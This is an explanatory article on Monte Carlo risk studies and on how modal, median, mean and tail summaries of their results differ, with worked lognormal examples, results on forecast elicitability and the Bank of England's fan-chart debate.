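# Modal outcomes, tails and the reporting of Monte Carlo results in risk analysis

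## How a Monte Carlo risk study works and what it produces

A Monte Carlo risk study estimates how large an uncertain loss could be, and how likely each size is, by running a computer model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Analysts use such studies for the cost of public projects, exposure to pollutants, investment losses, epidemics, climate damage and, more recently, the arrival of advanced AI. Each execution of the model with one draw of inputs is a run, and a set of runs is an ensemble. An ensemble often holds thousands or millions of runs, too many to read individually, so the analyst reports a summary, such as the most frequent result, the middle one, the average, a bad-case value or a range. If the results form a symmetric bell curve, the most frequent, middle and average results coincide. But risk results are often lopsided, with many small losses and a few enormous ones, and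 then two correct summaries of the same ensemble can differ by a factor of nearly thirty.

The method dates from the 1940s. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recovering from an illness, wanted to know how often a game of Canfield solitaire comes out successfully. His recollections, printed in Eckhardt's *Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, and the Monte Carlo Method* (1987), describe how he struggled with the combinatorics and then wondered whether to lay out a hundred games and count the wins. He saw that electronic computers could simulate neutron diffusion in the same way, and in March 1947 John von Neumann sent the Los Alamos weapons laboratory a detailed plan for doing so. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis suggested the name because Ulam had an uncle who borrowed money from relatives when he "just had to go to Monte Carlo". Metropolis's *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (1987)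 also credits Enrico Fermi with using the technique in Rome about fifteen years earlier without publishing it. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, dates the first computerized Monte Carlo simulation to April 1948, on ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

### From a model to an ensemble

JCGM (2008), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's international guidance on this use of Monte Carlo, divides the work into formulation, propagation and summarizing. The analyst makes nearly all the judgements about the subject during formulation, which involves deciding which quantity to estimate, listing the inputs it depends on, writing a model that turns inputs into output, and giving the inputs probability distributions.

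The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* uses the cost of 32 unmanned aircraft as an example. The model adds seven cost elements per aircraft, from airframe to software, and multiplies the total by 32. Each element has a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost, which define a triangular distribution that peaks at the most likely cost. Software has a minimum of $32.3 million per aircraft, a most likely cost of $35.5 million and a maximum of $52.5 million, so its cost can rise much further above the most likely figure than it can fall below it. In a real analysis, such numbers come from past programs and interviews with specialists. GAO cautions that expert ranges have tended to cover only 60 to 85 percent of the possible outcomes, so some estimators widen them.

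The analyst must also state how the inputs depend on one another. This step is easy to skip because most software treats inputs as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise. Gray, De Angelis and Ferson (2021) demonstrate the danger in *Towards Puffin*. They add five quantities, knowing only that each lies between 0 and 1, and ask how likely the total is to reach 4.5. If every value is equally likely and the quantities are independent, a million runs give a probability of 2.53 in 10,000, but nothing they knew justified either assumption. If every value is still equally likely but all five quantities always take the same value, the total reaches 4.5 whenever that shared value reaches 0.9. This happens one time in ten, so changing the dependence alone raises the risk almost 400-fold.

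JCGM handles dependent inputs by giving them a joint distribution, which assigns probabilities to combinations of values. Analysts often have no data from which to build one. In that case, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) advises them to try a range of assumed dependencies and report how much the findings change. It adds that dependence matters particularly when they are interested in the high end of the results.

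Propagating the inputs through the model is mechanical by comparison. For each independent input, the computer generates a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and looks up the input value that has that cumulative probability. For example, 0.5 gives the input's median, and 0.95 gives the value that the input exceeds 5% of the time. If inputs are dependent, the computer draws their values from the joint distribution instead. It runs the model on the drawn values, stores the result and repeats the process with new draws. At the end it sorts the results from smallest to largest. JCGM treats this sorted list as the method's primary output because every summary can be calculated from it.

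The number of runs needed depends on the shape of the output distribution and on which summary the analyst wants. JCGM suggests that a million runs will often give a 95% interval accurate to one or two significant digits. It also describes an adaptive procedure that adds batches of runs until the results change by no more than a chosen tolerance. If the model is too slow for that many runs, EPA generally recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into strata and draws from all of them, so fewer runs give the same precision.

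The model and the input distributions chosen by the analyst determine the distribution of the output. The runs are a way of computing that distribution, and they add no information about the world. JCGM interprets the distribution of a quantity as expressing a degree of belief based on the available information. If 5% of runs end in disaster, someone who accepts the model and its inputs should put the probability of disaster at 5%.

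### What each summary measures

One example can carry all the definitions. Take a loss, say in millions of dollars, that follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Lognormal quantities arise when many independent positive factors multiply together, as they do in many risk models. Let the median be 10 and the standard deviation of the logarithm 1.5. Each run then produces a loss

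X = 10 × exp(1.5 Z),

where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). One standard deviation up or down multiplies or divides the loss by about 4.5, so roughly two thirds of runs land between 2.2 and 45.

The median is the value that half the runs fall below. Half of all draws of Z are below 0, and Z = 0 gives a loss of 10.

A percentile is the value that a given percentage of runs fall below, so 95% of runs fall below the 95th percentile. Since 95% of standard normal draws are below 1.645, the 95th percentile of the loss is 10 × exp(1.5 × 1.645), or about 118. For the 99th percentile, the normal value is 2.326 and the loss is about 328. In finance, a percentile of the loss distribution is called value at risk.

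The mode is the most frequent outcome or, for a quantity that can take any value on a continuous scale, the peak of the probability density. Density is probability per unit of loss. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the lognormal density is

−ln x − (ln x − ln 10)² / (2 × 1.5²).

The first term raises the density at small losses, because a given interval on the logarithmic scale covers fewer dollars there and its probability is more concentrated. Setting the derivative with respect to ln x to zero gives ln x = ln 10 − 1.5², so the mode is 10 × exp(−2.25), or about 1.05. That corresponds to Z = −1.5. Only about 7% of normal draws are lower, so about 93% of runs produce a loss greater than the "most likely" one.

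In practice, analysts read the mode off a histogram, and JCGM notes that a histogram's resolution depends on the width of its bars. In this example, the tallest bar covers 1 to 2 and holds 8% of the runs when the bars are one unit wide, but covers 0 to 10 and holds half of the runs when they are ten units wide. The analyst can compute the median and the mean directly from the runs, without choosing a bar width.

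The mean, or expected value, is the probability-weighted average of all outcomes, and the average of the runs estimates it. Multiplying the normal density, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2), by the factor exp(1.5z) in the loss and completing the square gives exp(1.125) × exp(−(z − 1.5)²/2). This is the same bell curve, moved 1.5 to the right and scaled up by exp(1.125), or 3.08. The mean loss is therefore about 31. A run exceeds it when Z is above 0.75, which happens 23% of the time.

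The shifted curve also shows how much different runs contribute to the mean. The worst 5% of runs have Z above 1.645, which is only 0.145 above the centre of the shifted curve. About 44% of the curve's area lies to the right of that point, so these runs contribute about 44% of the mean. The milder half of the runs contributes less than 7%. The average loss within the worst 5%, which risk managers call the expected shortfall, is about 273.

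| Summary | Formula | Value | Share of runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 10 × exp(−1.5²) | 1.05 | 93% |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Mean | 10 × exp(1.5²/2) | 31 | 23% |
| 95th percentile | 10 × exp(1.5 × 1.645) | 118 | 5% |
| 99th percentile | 10 × exp(1.5 × 2.326) | 328 | 1% |

Some distributions have no mean. JCGM gives the Cauchy distribution as an example. Its extremes are so large and frequent that the average of the runs never settles, but it still has percentiles.

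An exceedance curve plots the probability that the loss exceeds each size. It equals one minus the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability of a loss at or below each size. To draw it from an ensemble, the analyst counts the share of runs above each value. In the example, the curve passes through 50% at a loss of 10, about 6% at 100 and about 0.1% at 1,000. A reader can take any percentile from the curve, but the mode is hard to see because it is the point where the curve falls most steeply. EPA asks for the density and the cumulative distribution together, on the same horizontal scale, because the density shows the mode and the shape while the cumulative plot shows the median and other percentiles.

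An interval gives two values and the probability that the outcome lies between them. Many intervals have the same probability. The symmetric 90% interval leaves out 5% of runs at each end, and here it stretches from 0.85 to 118. The shortest 90% interval covers the values where the density is highest, from about 0.02 to 68, and leaves out practically nothing except the worst tenth of the runs. Both are correct, but their upper ends differ by 50. JCGM therefore lists the type of interval among the details to report.

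### Sampling error, uncertainty and variability

An ensemble's spread, and the error in its summaries, can come from quite different sources, and more runs help with only one of them.

Sampling error comes from using a finite number of runs. The standard error of the mean is the typical distance between the average of the runs and the true mean of the distribution. It equals the standard deviation of the output divided by the square root of the number of runs. The lognormal loss has a standard deviation of about 90, so the standard error is about 0.9 with 10,000 runs and 0.09 with a million. Percentiles also have sampling error, which is generally larger further out in the tail.

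Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right input values for a given model. Suppose the evidence fits any log standard deviation from 1.2 to 1.8 equally well. With the median held at 10, the mean loss is about 21 if the log standard deviation is 1.2 and 51 if it is 1.8. A billion runs at 1.5 would give a very precise mean of 30.8 but would not show that range. Saracco and Pia (2013), in *An exact framework for uncertainty quantification in Monte Carlo simulation*, mathematically separate parameter uncertainty from sampling error for simulations of particles passing through matter. As the number of simulated events grows, the sampling error vanishes, but the spread caused by uncertain physical data remains in full.

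Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right equations, variables and dependencies. For example, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that a rebuilt forecasting model gave a median date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. Most of the shift came from a new treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, and the remodelling changed the forecasters' views more than the new data did. Drawing different input values for the old model would not have shown the effect of changing its equations.

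Variability means real differences between people, places or times. EPA's examples include body weight and how much water people drink. Measuring more people gives a better estimate of the spread in these amounts but doesn't reduce it. The average concentration of a pollutant at a contaminated site, however, is a single number that could be estimated more precisely with further sampling. Engineers often call variability "aleatory uncertainty" and lack of knowledge "epistemic uncertainty", as Gray and colleagues do.

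A study that samples variability and uncertainty in the same loop produces a single distribution whose percentages are hard to interpret. "Five percent of runs exceed the safe dose" could mean that one resident in twenty is over the limit, or that there is a 5% chance that every resident is. These situations may call for different decisions, which is one reason EPA wants variability and uncertainty distinguished wherever possible.

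### The median-input run and the median of the runs

Instead of a full ensemble, analysts sometimes show a single run with every input at its median. This takes little computation and gives one concrete path. The run's result can differ from the median of the ensemble, though people easily confuse the two. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the "arrival date with median parameters" separately from the median arrival date and notes that the first sometimes differs significantly from the median of the Monte Carlo simulations.

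An example with two copies of the lognormal loss shows why. Suppose a company has two sites, each with an independent loss of median 10, and the output is the total. With both inputs at their medians, the model returns 20. The median of the runs is about 30, and only about 37% of runs come in at 20 or less, because a bad loss at one site adds far more to the total than a mild loss at the other takes away. The median total must exceed 20 because the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, and is larger whenever the numbers differ. For these two losses, twice that square root has a median of exactly 20.

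The shortcut does work in some models. If the output depends on a single input and always rises with it, the median input gives the median output. The same is true for a sum of normal inputs or a product of independent lognormal inputs. In any linear model, a run at the mean inputs gives the mean output, so the company's mean total is 31 plus 31. JCGM points out that in a nonlinear model the mean output generally differs from the result of a run at the mean inputs. For example, the lognormal loss depends on Z, which has a mean of 0. A run at Z = 0 gives a loss of 10, but the mean loss is 31.

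Setting every input to its most likely value can mislead even when the model only adds its inputs. GAO's seven most likely costs add up to $77 million per aircraft, or $2.47 billion for the fleet. The simulated median is $2.61 billion, and the chance of spending $2.47 billion or less is about 15%. A manager who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget would need $2.79 billion. Most of the gap between $2.47 billion and the median comes from software, whose triangular distribution has a median of about $39.4 million per aircraft and a most likely cost of $35.5 million. A run with all seven inputs at their medians would give about $2.61 billion, almost the same as the simulated median, because these distributions are only mildly skewed compared with the lognormal loss.

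## When the most frequent outcome misleads

The mode is the best single forecast when every miss is equally bad, however large. For example, someone betting on the total of two dice loses the same stake whether they are off by one or by five, so they should bet on seven, which comes up one time in six, more often than any other total. In most risk decisions, though, the size of the miss matters. A city that budgets for a $1 million flood can probably find the extra money if the flood costs $2 million, but not if it costs $300 million. In such cases the best single number is usually some other summary of the simulation runs, and it can be far from the mode.

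### Matching the forecast to the cost of error

A loss function assigns a penalty to each size of forecast error. Let x be the forecast and Y the outcome. If the penalty is the squared error, (x − Y)², its average over all outcomes equals the variance of Y plus (x − mean)². The choice of x doesn't affect the variance, so the average penalty is smallest when x is the mean.

If the penalty for a forecast x is its absolute error, |x − Y|, then raising the forecast by a dollar adds a dollar to the penalty for every run below it and subtracts a dollar for every run above it. The two effects balance when half the runs lie on each side, so the median is the best forecast. If the penalty for each dollar of underestimate is instead 19 times the penalty for a dollar of overestimate, the effects balance when 95% of runs lie below the forecast, at the 95th percentile.

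Choosing the mode as the forecast assumes that all misses carry the same penalty. On a continuous scale an exact hit has probability zero, so the forecaster needs some tolerance, such as counting any outcome within $500,000 of the forecast as a hit. The table applies three penalty rules to the lognormal loss from the previous section, which has a median of $10 million and a log standard deviation of 1.5.

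| Forecast ($ million) | Runs within 0.5 of it | Average absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 1.05 | 8% | 29.8 | 94.5 |
| Median, 10 | 2.7% | 26.7 | 92.1 |
| Mean, 30.8 | 0.7% | 33.7 | 89.7 |

Each of the three forecasts is best in one column. The mode even has a lower average absolute error than the mean, because the mean lies far above most of the runs. Whether the mean is the more careful choice therefore depends on the consequences of errors.

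An organization that asks for a forecast and chooses its error measure afterwards can reward the wrong people. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows this with a simulated asset whose daily value is the square of a normally distributed quantity with changing volatility. A "statistician" knows each day's volatility and forecasts the true mean. A "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day and an "optimist" forecasts 5 every day. Over 100,000 days the statistician has the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist has the lowest error relative to the forecast.

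The density of a squared normal quantity peaks at zero, so the pessimist's constant is close to the mode. It does well on absolute error because the median is also much lower than the mean. The statistician has lost no skill, but she reports the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. When Gneiting has her report the median instead, which is about 0.455 times the mean, her absolute error drops to 0.86.

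Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the loss function beforehand or name the summary they want and then score it with a loss function that suits that summary. Otherwise, forecasters may report different summaries. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who warned in 2009 that when people are asked for their "best prediction", some may report a mean, others a median or a mode, and others a percentile.

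### Why modal forecasts are hard to check

Naming the summary works only if a suitable loss function exists. Statisticians call a summary elicitable if some loss function is lowest on average exactly when the forecaster reports that summary. The mean and the median are elicitable. The mode of a discrete quantity, such as the total of two dice, is also elicitable, because the forecaster can lose one point for any wrong answer and none for the right one. Expected shortfall, discussed in the next section, is not elicitable on its own.

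The mode of a continuous quantity isn't elicitable either. Heinrich proved this in 2014 for the case where the distribution may have any density, using densities with a tall, narrow spike that holds almost no probability. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) raised the objection that real quantities rarely have such densities, and showed that the result still holds for continuous densities with a single peak.

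The argument that no loss function always gives the mode the lowest average loss runs roughly as follows. Suppose there were such a function, and take a distribution that is almost flat between 0 and 10, with a slight peak at 3. A forecast of 3 must then have a lower average loss than a forecast of 7. If the peak is at 7 instead, the reverse must hold. As the peaks shrink, both distributions approach the same flat distribution, so the two forecasts must have equal average loss over that interval. Repeating this for intervals with other endpoints, and with peaks in other places, shows that every forecast must have the same loss at practically every outcome, so the function cannot favour any forecast. The underlying problem is that a tiny change in a density can move its peak a long way, which is not true of the mean of a quantity confined to a fixed range.

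Some summaries that are not elicitable can still be computed from ones that are. The variance, for example, can be computed from the mean and the mean of the square. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) prove in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that, under a fairly weak technical condition, the mode cannot be computed from any finite list of elicitable summaries.

A common substitute for the mode is the modal interval, the interval of a chosen width that holds the most probability. Its midpoint can be elicited with a score that deducts a point whenever the outcome lies more than half the width from the forecast. The midpoint approaches the mode as the width shrinks, but a very small width can make the estimate unreliable. Heinrich tested six widths on samples from a distribution with two peaks of unequal height, running 1,000 trials for each width. The estimated midpoint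 was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of the 1,000 trials, and the success rate fell further for the narrowest intervals. A narrow interval contains few sample points, so which peak looks taller depends on chance. The same can happen when an analyst reads the mode of an ensemble off a histogram with very thin bars.

These results mean that no average score can reliably rank two agencies that both publish the mode of future inflation. Comparing their mean squared errors favours whichever agency shifts its forecast from the mode towards the mean. A long run of errors in one direction does not prove that the forecasts were bad either, because a perfect modal forecast of the lognormal loss would be too low 93% of the time.

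Forecasts of the mode can still be tested with enough data. In *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) test whether information available to the forecaster could have predicted the errors, using a smoothed version of the modal interval that narrows as observations accumulate. They applied the test to nearly 4,000 answers from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked people what they expected to earn in four months. The answers were consistent with rational forecasts of the mode, but not of the mean or median. Federal Reserve staff forecasts of US economic growth showed the opposite pattern and were consistent with forecasts of the mean. People asked a vague question seem to report different summaries, as Engelberg and colleagues had suspected.

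An agency that publishes forecasts four times a year needs decades to collect a few hundred, so such a test is of limited use to it. Publishing a full distribution would make checking much easier, because reviewers could count how often outcomes land in each band, whatever number the agency puts in the headline.

### Bin width and scale

Modal intervals avoid the arbitrary starting points of histogram bars, but their location still depends on the chosen width. For the lognormal loss, the most probable interval $1 million wide runs from about $0.67 million to $1.67 million, and the most probable one $10 million wide runs from $0.11 million to $10.11 million. A forecaster who wins a prize for coming within $0.5 million should therefore say about $1.2 million, while one allowed an error of $5 million should say about $5.1 million. Gustav Fechner, the German psychologist who called the mode the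 "densest value" in the nineteenth century, warned that it is not straightforward to find in raw data.

The mode also depends on the scale of measurement, and neither more runs nor a better choice of histogram bars can change that. Density is probability per unit, so stretching the units unevenly moves the peak. If Y = g(X), the density of Y equals the density of X divided by the absolute value of g′(x). For a logarithm, g′(x) is 1/x, so the density is multiplied by x, which cancels the factor that pulled the lognormal's peak towards small losses. The logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve that peaks at ln 10, so the mode on a logarithmic scale is $10 million, the median, compared with $1.05 million on a dollar scale.

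The difference grows if the analyst inverts the quantity. Suppose the same distribution describes how many years a project will take. The most likely duration is 1.05 years. The analyst could equally describe the project by its speed, in projects per year, which is lognormal with a median of 0.1. The most likely speed is 0.1 × exp(−2.25), or about 0.0105 projects per year, and a project at that speed takes 95 years. Both modes are correct for the same ensemble. The mean also changes, since the mean duration is 31 years but the mean speed of 0.31 projects per year corresponds to about three years. The median is 10 years either way, because sorting the runs by speed reverses their order.

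Costs and durations often have a natural scale, since people pay in dollars and wait in years. Analysts use several scales for quantities that vary over many powers of ten, such as growth rates, doubling times or concentrations, so a "most likely value" for one of these quantities means little unless they state the scale.

### Adding and chaining the most likely steps

Most projects and forecasts have several parts, and people often estimate the most likely overall outcome by combining the most likely outcome of each part. Suppose a programme faces five successive, independent delays, each exponentially distributed with a mean of one year. The density of a delay of t years is exp(−t), which is highest at zero, so the mode of each delay is zero. Adding the modes gives a total delay of zero.

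The density of the total delay is t⁴ exp(−t) / 24. It is zero at t = 0 because a total near zero requires all five delays to be near zero. Setting the derivative of its logarithm, 4/t − 1, to zero puts the mode at 4 years. The median is about 4.7 years and the mean is 5. A planner who used the most likely value for every step, which is zero, would predict no total delay and would almost certainly be wrong, since the chance that the total stays below even one year is about 0.4%.

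Medians don't add either, as the example of the company with two sites showed. Five median delays of 0.69 years add up to about 3.5 years, but only 27% of runs finish that soon. Means do add, even if the delays depend on one another, provided the means exist.

Cost estimates usually have milder skew, but the same error builds up as the number of items grows. GAO's triangular distribution for software has a mean $4.6 million above its most likely cost. If a project has seven independent items with this distribution, the gap between the sum of their most likely costs and the mean total is seven times as large, or $32 million. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of items, from $4.4 million to $11.7 million. A single item has a 16% chance of costing no more than its most likely cost, but the total has less than a 1% chance of staying within the sum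 of the most likely costs. The gap keeps growing faster than the standard deviation as items are added, so a budget that sums most likely costs can become less achievable as it becomes more detailed.

Dependence between the costs limits the effect. If all seven rose and fell together perfectly, the chance would stay at 16%. Real projects lie somewhere between independence and perfect dependence. Whatever the dependence, a budget for the average cost should be the sum of the means, and a budget with a stated chance of success should be a percentile of the simulated totals.

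A sequence of events can also be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the 80% figures are unconditional, the probability depends on how the steps are linked. It could be as high as 80%, if the steps always happen together, or as low as zero.

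The 11% path may still be the most likely of all the paths. If the steps are independent, any particular path with a single deviation has a probability of only 2.7%, but there are ten such paths, so the probability of exactly one deviation is 27%. The probability of exactly two is 30%, which makes two the most likely number of deviations even though the most likely path has none. As with bin width, the answer depends on how the analyst groups the outcomes. This matters when reading a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027*, whose title gives its authors' modal year at the time of writing, not their median.

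### The Bank of England's fan chart

The Bank of England sets UK interest rates to keep inflation at 2%. For decades, its Monetary Policy Committee has published forecasts of inflation and economic growth over the next three years, usually four times a year. In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), describes the forecasts as modal, meaning they gave the most likely value of each variable. The Bank surrounded this central path with a fan chart, a set of shaded bands that widen with time. The Committee judged that the outcome would fall within the narrow band around the mode about 30% of the time and within the whole fan 90% of the time.

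The Bank based the fan's width on its own forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those of 2020, rather than on a Monte Carlo ensemble of its model. Committee members could then adjust the fan. They seldom widened or narrowed it, but more often skewed it when they thought the outcome was more likely to be above the central path than below it. Bernanke considered using a model to derive consistent fans for inflation, growth and unemployment, but called this impractical because it would take hundreds of forecast simulations with different combinations of economic shocks. He added that Monte Carlo exercises are invalid if the distributions of the shocks are not stable.

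To draw a lopsided fan, the Bank used the two-piece normal distribution. It joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at their common peak, μ, which is the mode:

f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₁²) for x below μ,

f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₂²) for x above μ.

Here σ₁ and σ₂ set the spread on each side, and A = √(2/π) / (σ₁ + σ₂) makes the total probability equal to one. In *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, Wallis (2014) traces the curve to a book by Fechner published in 1897, ten years after his death. Fechner wanted a law of error for quantities whose mean, median and mode differ, which he considered the usual case. The distribution became widely known a century later, when the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank adopted it.

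The probability above the mode is σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂), and the gap between the mean and the mode is

mean − mode = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁), or about 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁).

Suppose the central path shows inflation exactly at the 2% target, with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2 percentage points. The mean is then 2.8%, the median is about 2.6%, and inflation is twice as likely to end up above the target as below it. The central path alone doesn't show this, so the Bank also published mean forecasts. According to Bernanke, the Committee in principle took both the central path and the mean into account when it set interest rates.

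Even the central path was the most likely outcome only under certain assumptions. The Bank took the future path of interest rates from financial markets and government policy from official announcements, whether or not the Committee believed in them. In August 2022 it forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that the government would give households no more help with energy bills, although most people expected more help. Bernanke also noted that the Bank was using a mean path for interest rates in an otherwise modal forecast, because market prices reflect the mean of future rates, leaving aside the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk.

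Bernanke recommended that the Bank abolish the fan charts. He found that the Committee's adjustments to width and skew had little or no basis in data or quantitative analysis and so gave a false sense of precision. Changes to the inflation fan did not systematically lead to matching changes in the fans for growth and unemployment, although the three variables influence one another. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts, which the media rarely showed. These reasons had little to do with the mode at the centre of the charts. He wanted the Bank to publish its record of forecast errors, descriptions of the main risks, and selected scenarios showing what would happen if particular risks occurred.

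He also wanted it to drop the mean forecasts. The two recommendations belong together because, under the formula, the gap between the published mean and the mode depended entirely on σ₂ − σ₁, the skew that Committee members had chosen by judgement. If that skew had no firm basis, neither did the mean. In a footnote, Bernanke mentions the "radical step" of constructing the whole forecast in means instead of modes, but he does not recommend it. His proposal therefore kept the modal forecast and removed the mean, which had shown how far the risks pulled the average away from the mode.

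On the day the review appeared, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. It conceded that the fan charts had not communicated risks to the public effectively, but left open whether scenarios could replace them. Some economists doubted that they could. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, accepts that the Bank's fans relied heavily on judgement but argues that scenarios and probability distributions do different jobs. A scenario traces the effects of one risk, but doesn't give the probability of that risk or cover risks that nobody selected. Coroneo thinks the distribution matters most when risks are lopsided and the policymaker minds errors in one direction more than in the other, which is also when a mode is least adequate. She points to statistical methods that estimate the whole distribution from data and so address Bernanke's complaint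 about ad hoc skew.

Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, compared the fans with quantile regressions, which estimate each percentile of the outcome directly from economic data. They found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell in the bands about as often as the Bank had said, and the growth fans less so. The regressions did better in some respects, especially in the tails. These results weaken the claim that the inflation fans contained no useful information, but support Bernanke's view that judgement was a poor way to set their shape.

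The Bank has so far kept its fan charts but removed the skew that the Committee set by judgement. In *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced in October that fan charts would continue "for now", based only on historical forecast errors, and that the Committee would express its views on the balance of risks in words. They also now described the central projection as one that a majority of the Committee considers a reasonable baseline. From November 2025 the Bank published detailed scenarios alongside that projection, as its governor explained in Bailey (2025), *Opening Remarks*.

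The new baseline in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February represents how most members expected the economy to develop if neither of two main risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, materialized to a meaningful degree. That path may or may not be the most likely one (the mode), and it doesn't show how likely those risks are.

In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios instead of a central forecast because of uncertainty caused by the Iran war (Reuters, 2026). In the least inflationary one, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year and then fell slightly below 2%. In *Central reservations*, a speech given that June, Committee member Alan Taylor (2026) recalls only one recent precedent, in May 2020, when the Bank replaced its forecast with a single illustrative scenario. That scenario was the Committee's best collective guess in the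 first months of the pandemic, whereas none of the three scenarios of April 2026 was intended as a best guess.

Taylor thinks the central forecast should be kept, because scenarios cannot provide a baseline probability distribution or replace a coherent view of the most likely path. He also defends the fan chart, which showed lopsided risks and reminded readers how easily a single-number forecast can be wrong. He thinks its poor reputation came mainly from errors in the central forecast and the skew used to build the chart, and from the mixing of past errors with ad hoc judgement. Taylor and Bernanke agree about much of what was wrong with the fan chart but disagree about whether to repair it.

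### Where the mode is the right summary

The mode is usually the best summary to use when the outcomes are separate categories, which cannot be meaningfully averaged, and the decision is to pick one. A doctor choosing which of three infections to treat first should choose the most probable if the treatments are equally safe and the infections equally dangerous. If one infection is much more dangerous, however, delaying its treatment could do more harm, and the doctor may be right to treat it first even if it is less likely.

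For a distribution with one peak and little skew, the choice of summary hardly matters. If the two sides of a two-piece normal have spreads of 1.0 and 1.1, the mean exceeds the mode by only 0.08, which is small compared with the uncertainty in almost any forecast. An analyst who has checked that the output has this shape can report whichever summary the audience knows best.

The mode can also describe a typical case in skewed data. *Bayesian Modal Regression based on Mixture Distributions* (2022) uses the deposits of US bank holding companies as an example. A few giant banks pull the mean far to the right, and the median also lies above the mode. The paper describes the mode as much easier to locate and interpret than the other two because it is where the plotted density peaks. That is a good argument for using the mode to describe an ordinary bank. Someone who wants the total deposits in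 the system needs the mean, multiplied by the number of banks.

People also seem to find the mode natural to report. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite an experiment by Kröger and Pierrot in which participants asked to summarize their beliefs in one number most often chose the mode. In a much older study by Peterson and Miller, people with the right incentives predicted modes and medians accurately but had trouble with means. These findings support the common practice of asking specialists for a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum when setting up a model. The computer can then work out the mean and the percentiles of the total.

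Planners often need a concrete course of events to plan for. Suppose a port has a 60% chance of staying open next year and a 40% chance of closing. The mean is a port that is 60% open, and a shipping company that prepares for it will be prepared for neither outcome. The company can instead plan for the open port in detail, including its staffing, contracts and traffic. It can then do the same for the closed port, since a 40% chance is too high to ignore.

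## Estimating rare, severe outcomes, with examples from finance

The port in the last example would close in about 40% of simulated runs, so even a small ensemble would be enough to estimate that risk well. The losses that bankrupt a company are usually much rarer. If a loss occurs in one run in a thousand, an ensemble of 10,000 runs contains about ten examples, and the analyst has to estimate the size of the loss from those ten. Banks face this problem every day, and their methods and mistakes are unusually well documented.

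### The standard error of a percentile

Let q be a chosen share of runs, such as 0.99, and let x be the true value of that percentile. The number of runs that fall below x varies by chance, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, so the share of runs below x typically misses q by √(q(1 − q)/N). Dividing that error by the density at x, f(x), converts it from a share of runs into dollars:

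standard error = √(q(1 − q)/N) / f(x).

For the lognormal loss used earlier, the 99th percentile is $328 million and the density there is about 0.000054 per million dollars. With 1,000 runs, the square root of 0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000 is 0.00315, and dividing this by the density gives a standard error of about $58 million.

| Percentile | True value ($ million) | Standard error, 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
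|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 95th | 118 | 12 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 99th | 328 | 58 | 18 | 1.8 |

With 1,000 runs, the error is 6% for the median but 18% for the 99th percentile. The density is low in the tail, so a small error in the share of runs becomes a large error in dollars.

The formula assumes independent runs. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, a 2012 paper, proves a more general version for simulations in which each draw depends on the one before. That version includes the covariances between draws, which are zero when the runs are independent.

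In practice the analyst doesn't know f(x) and would have to estimate it from the same few tail runs, but counting ranks avoids this problem. Among 10,000 runs, the number below the true 99th percentile has a mean of 9,900 and a standard deviation of about 10. The true percentile therefore lies between the 9,880th and 9,920th smallest results with roughly 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. Such intervals leave out uncertainty about the inputs, as Vahdat and Shashaani (2022) warn in *Robust Output Analysis with Monte-Carlo Methodology*.

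### When no run shows the event

If none of 10,000 runs ends in disaster, disaster may still have a positive probability p in the model. The chance of seeing no disaster in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N, or approximately exp(−Np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when Np equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so 3/N is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. For 10,000 runs the bound is 0.03%. Ruling out a probability of one in a million at the same confidence level takes about three million runs without a disaster.

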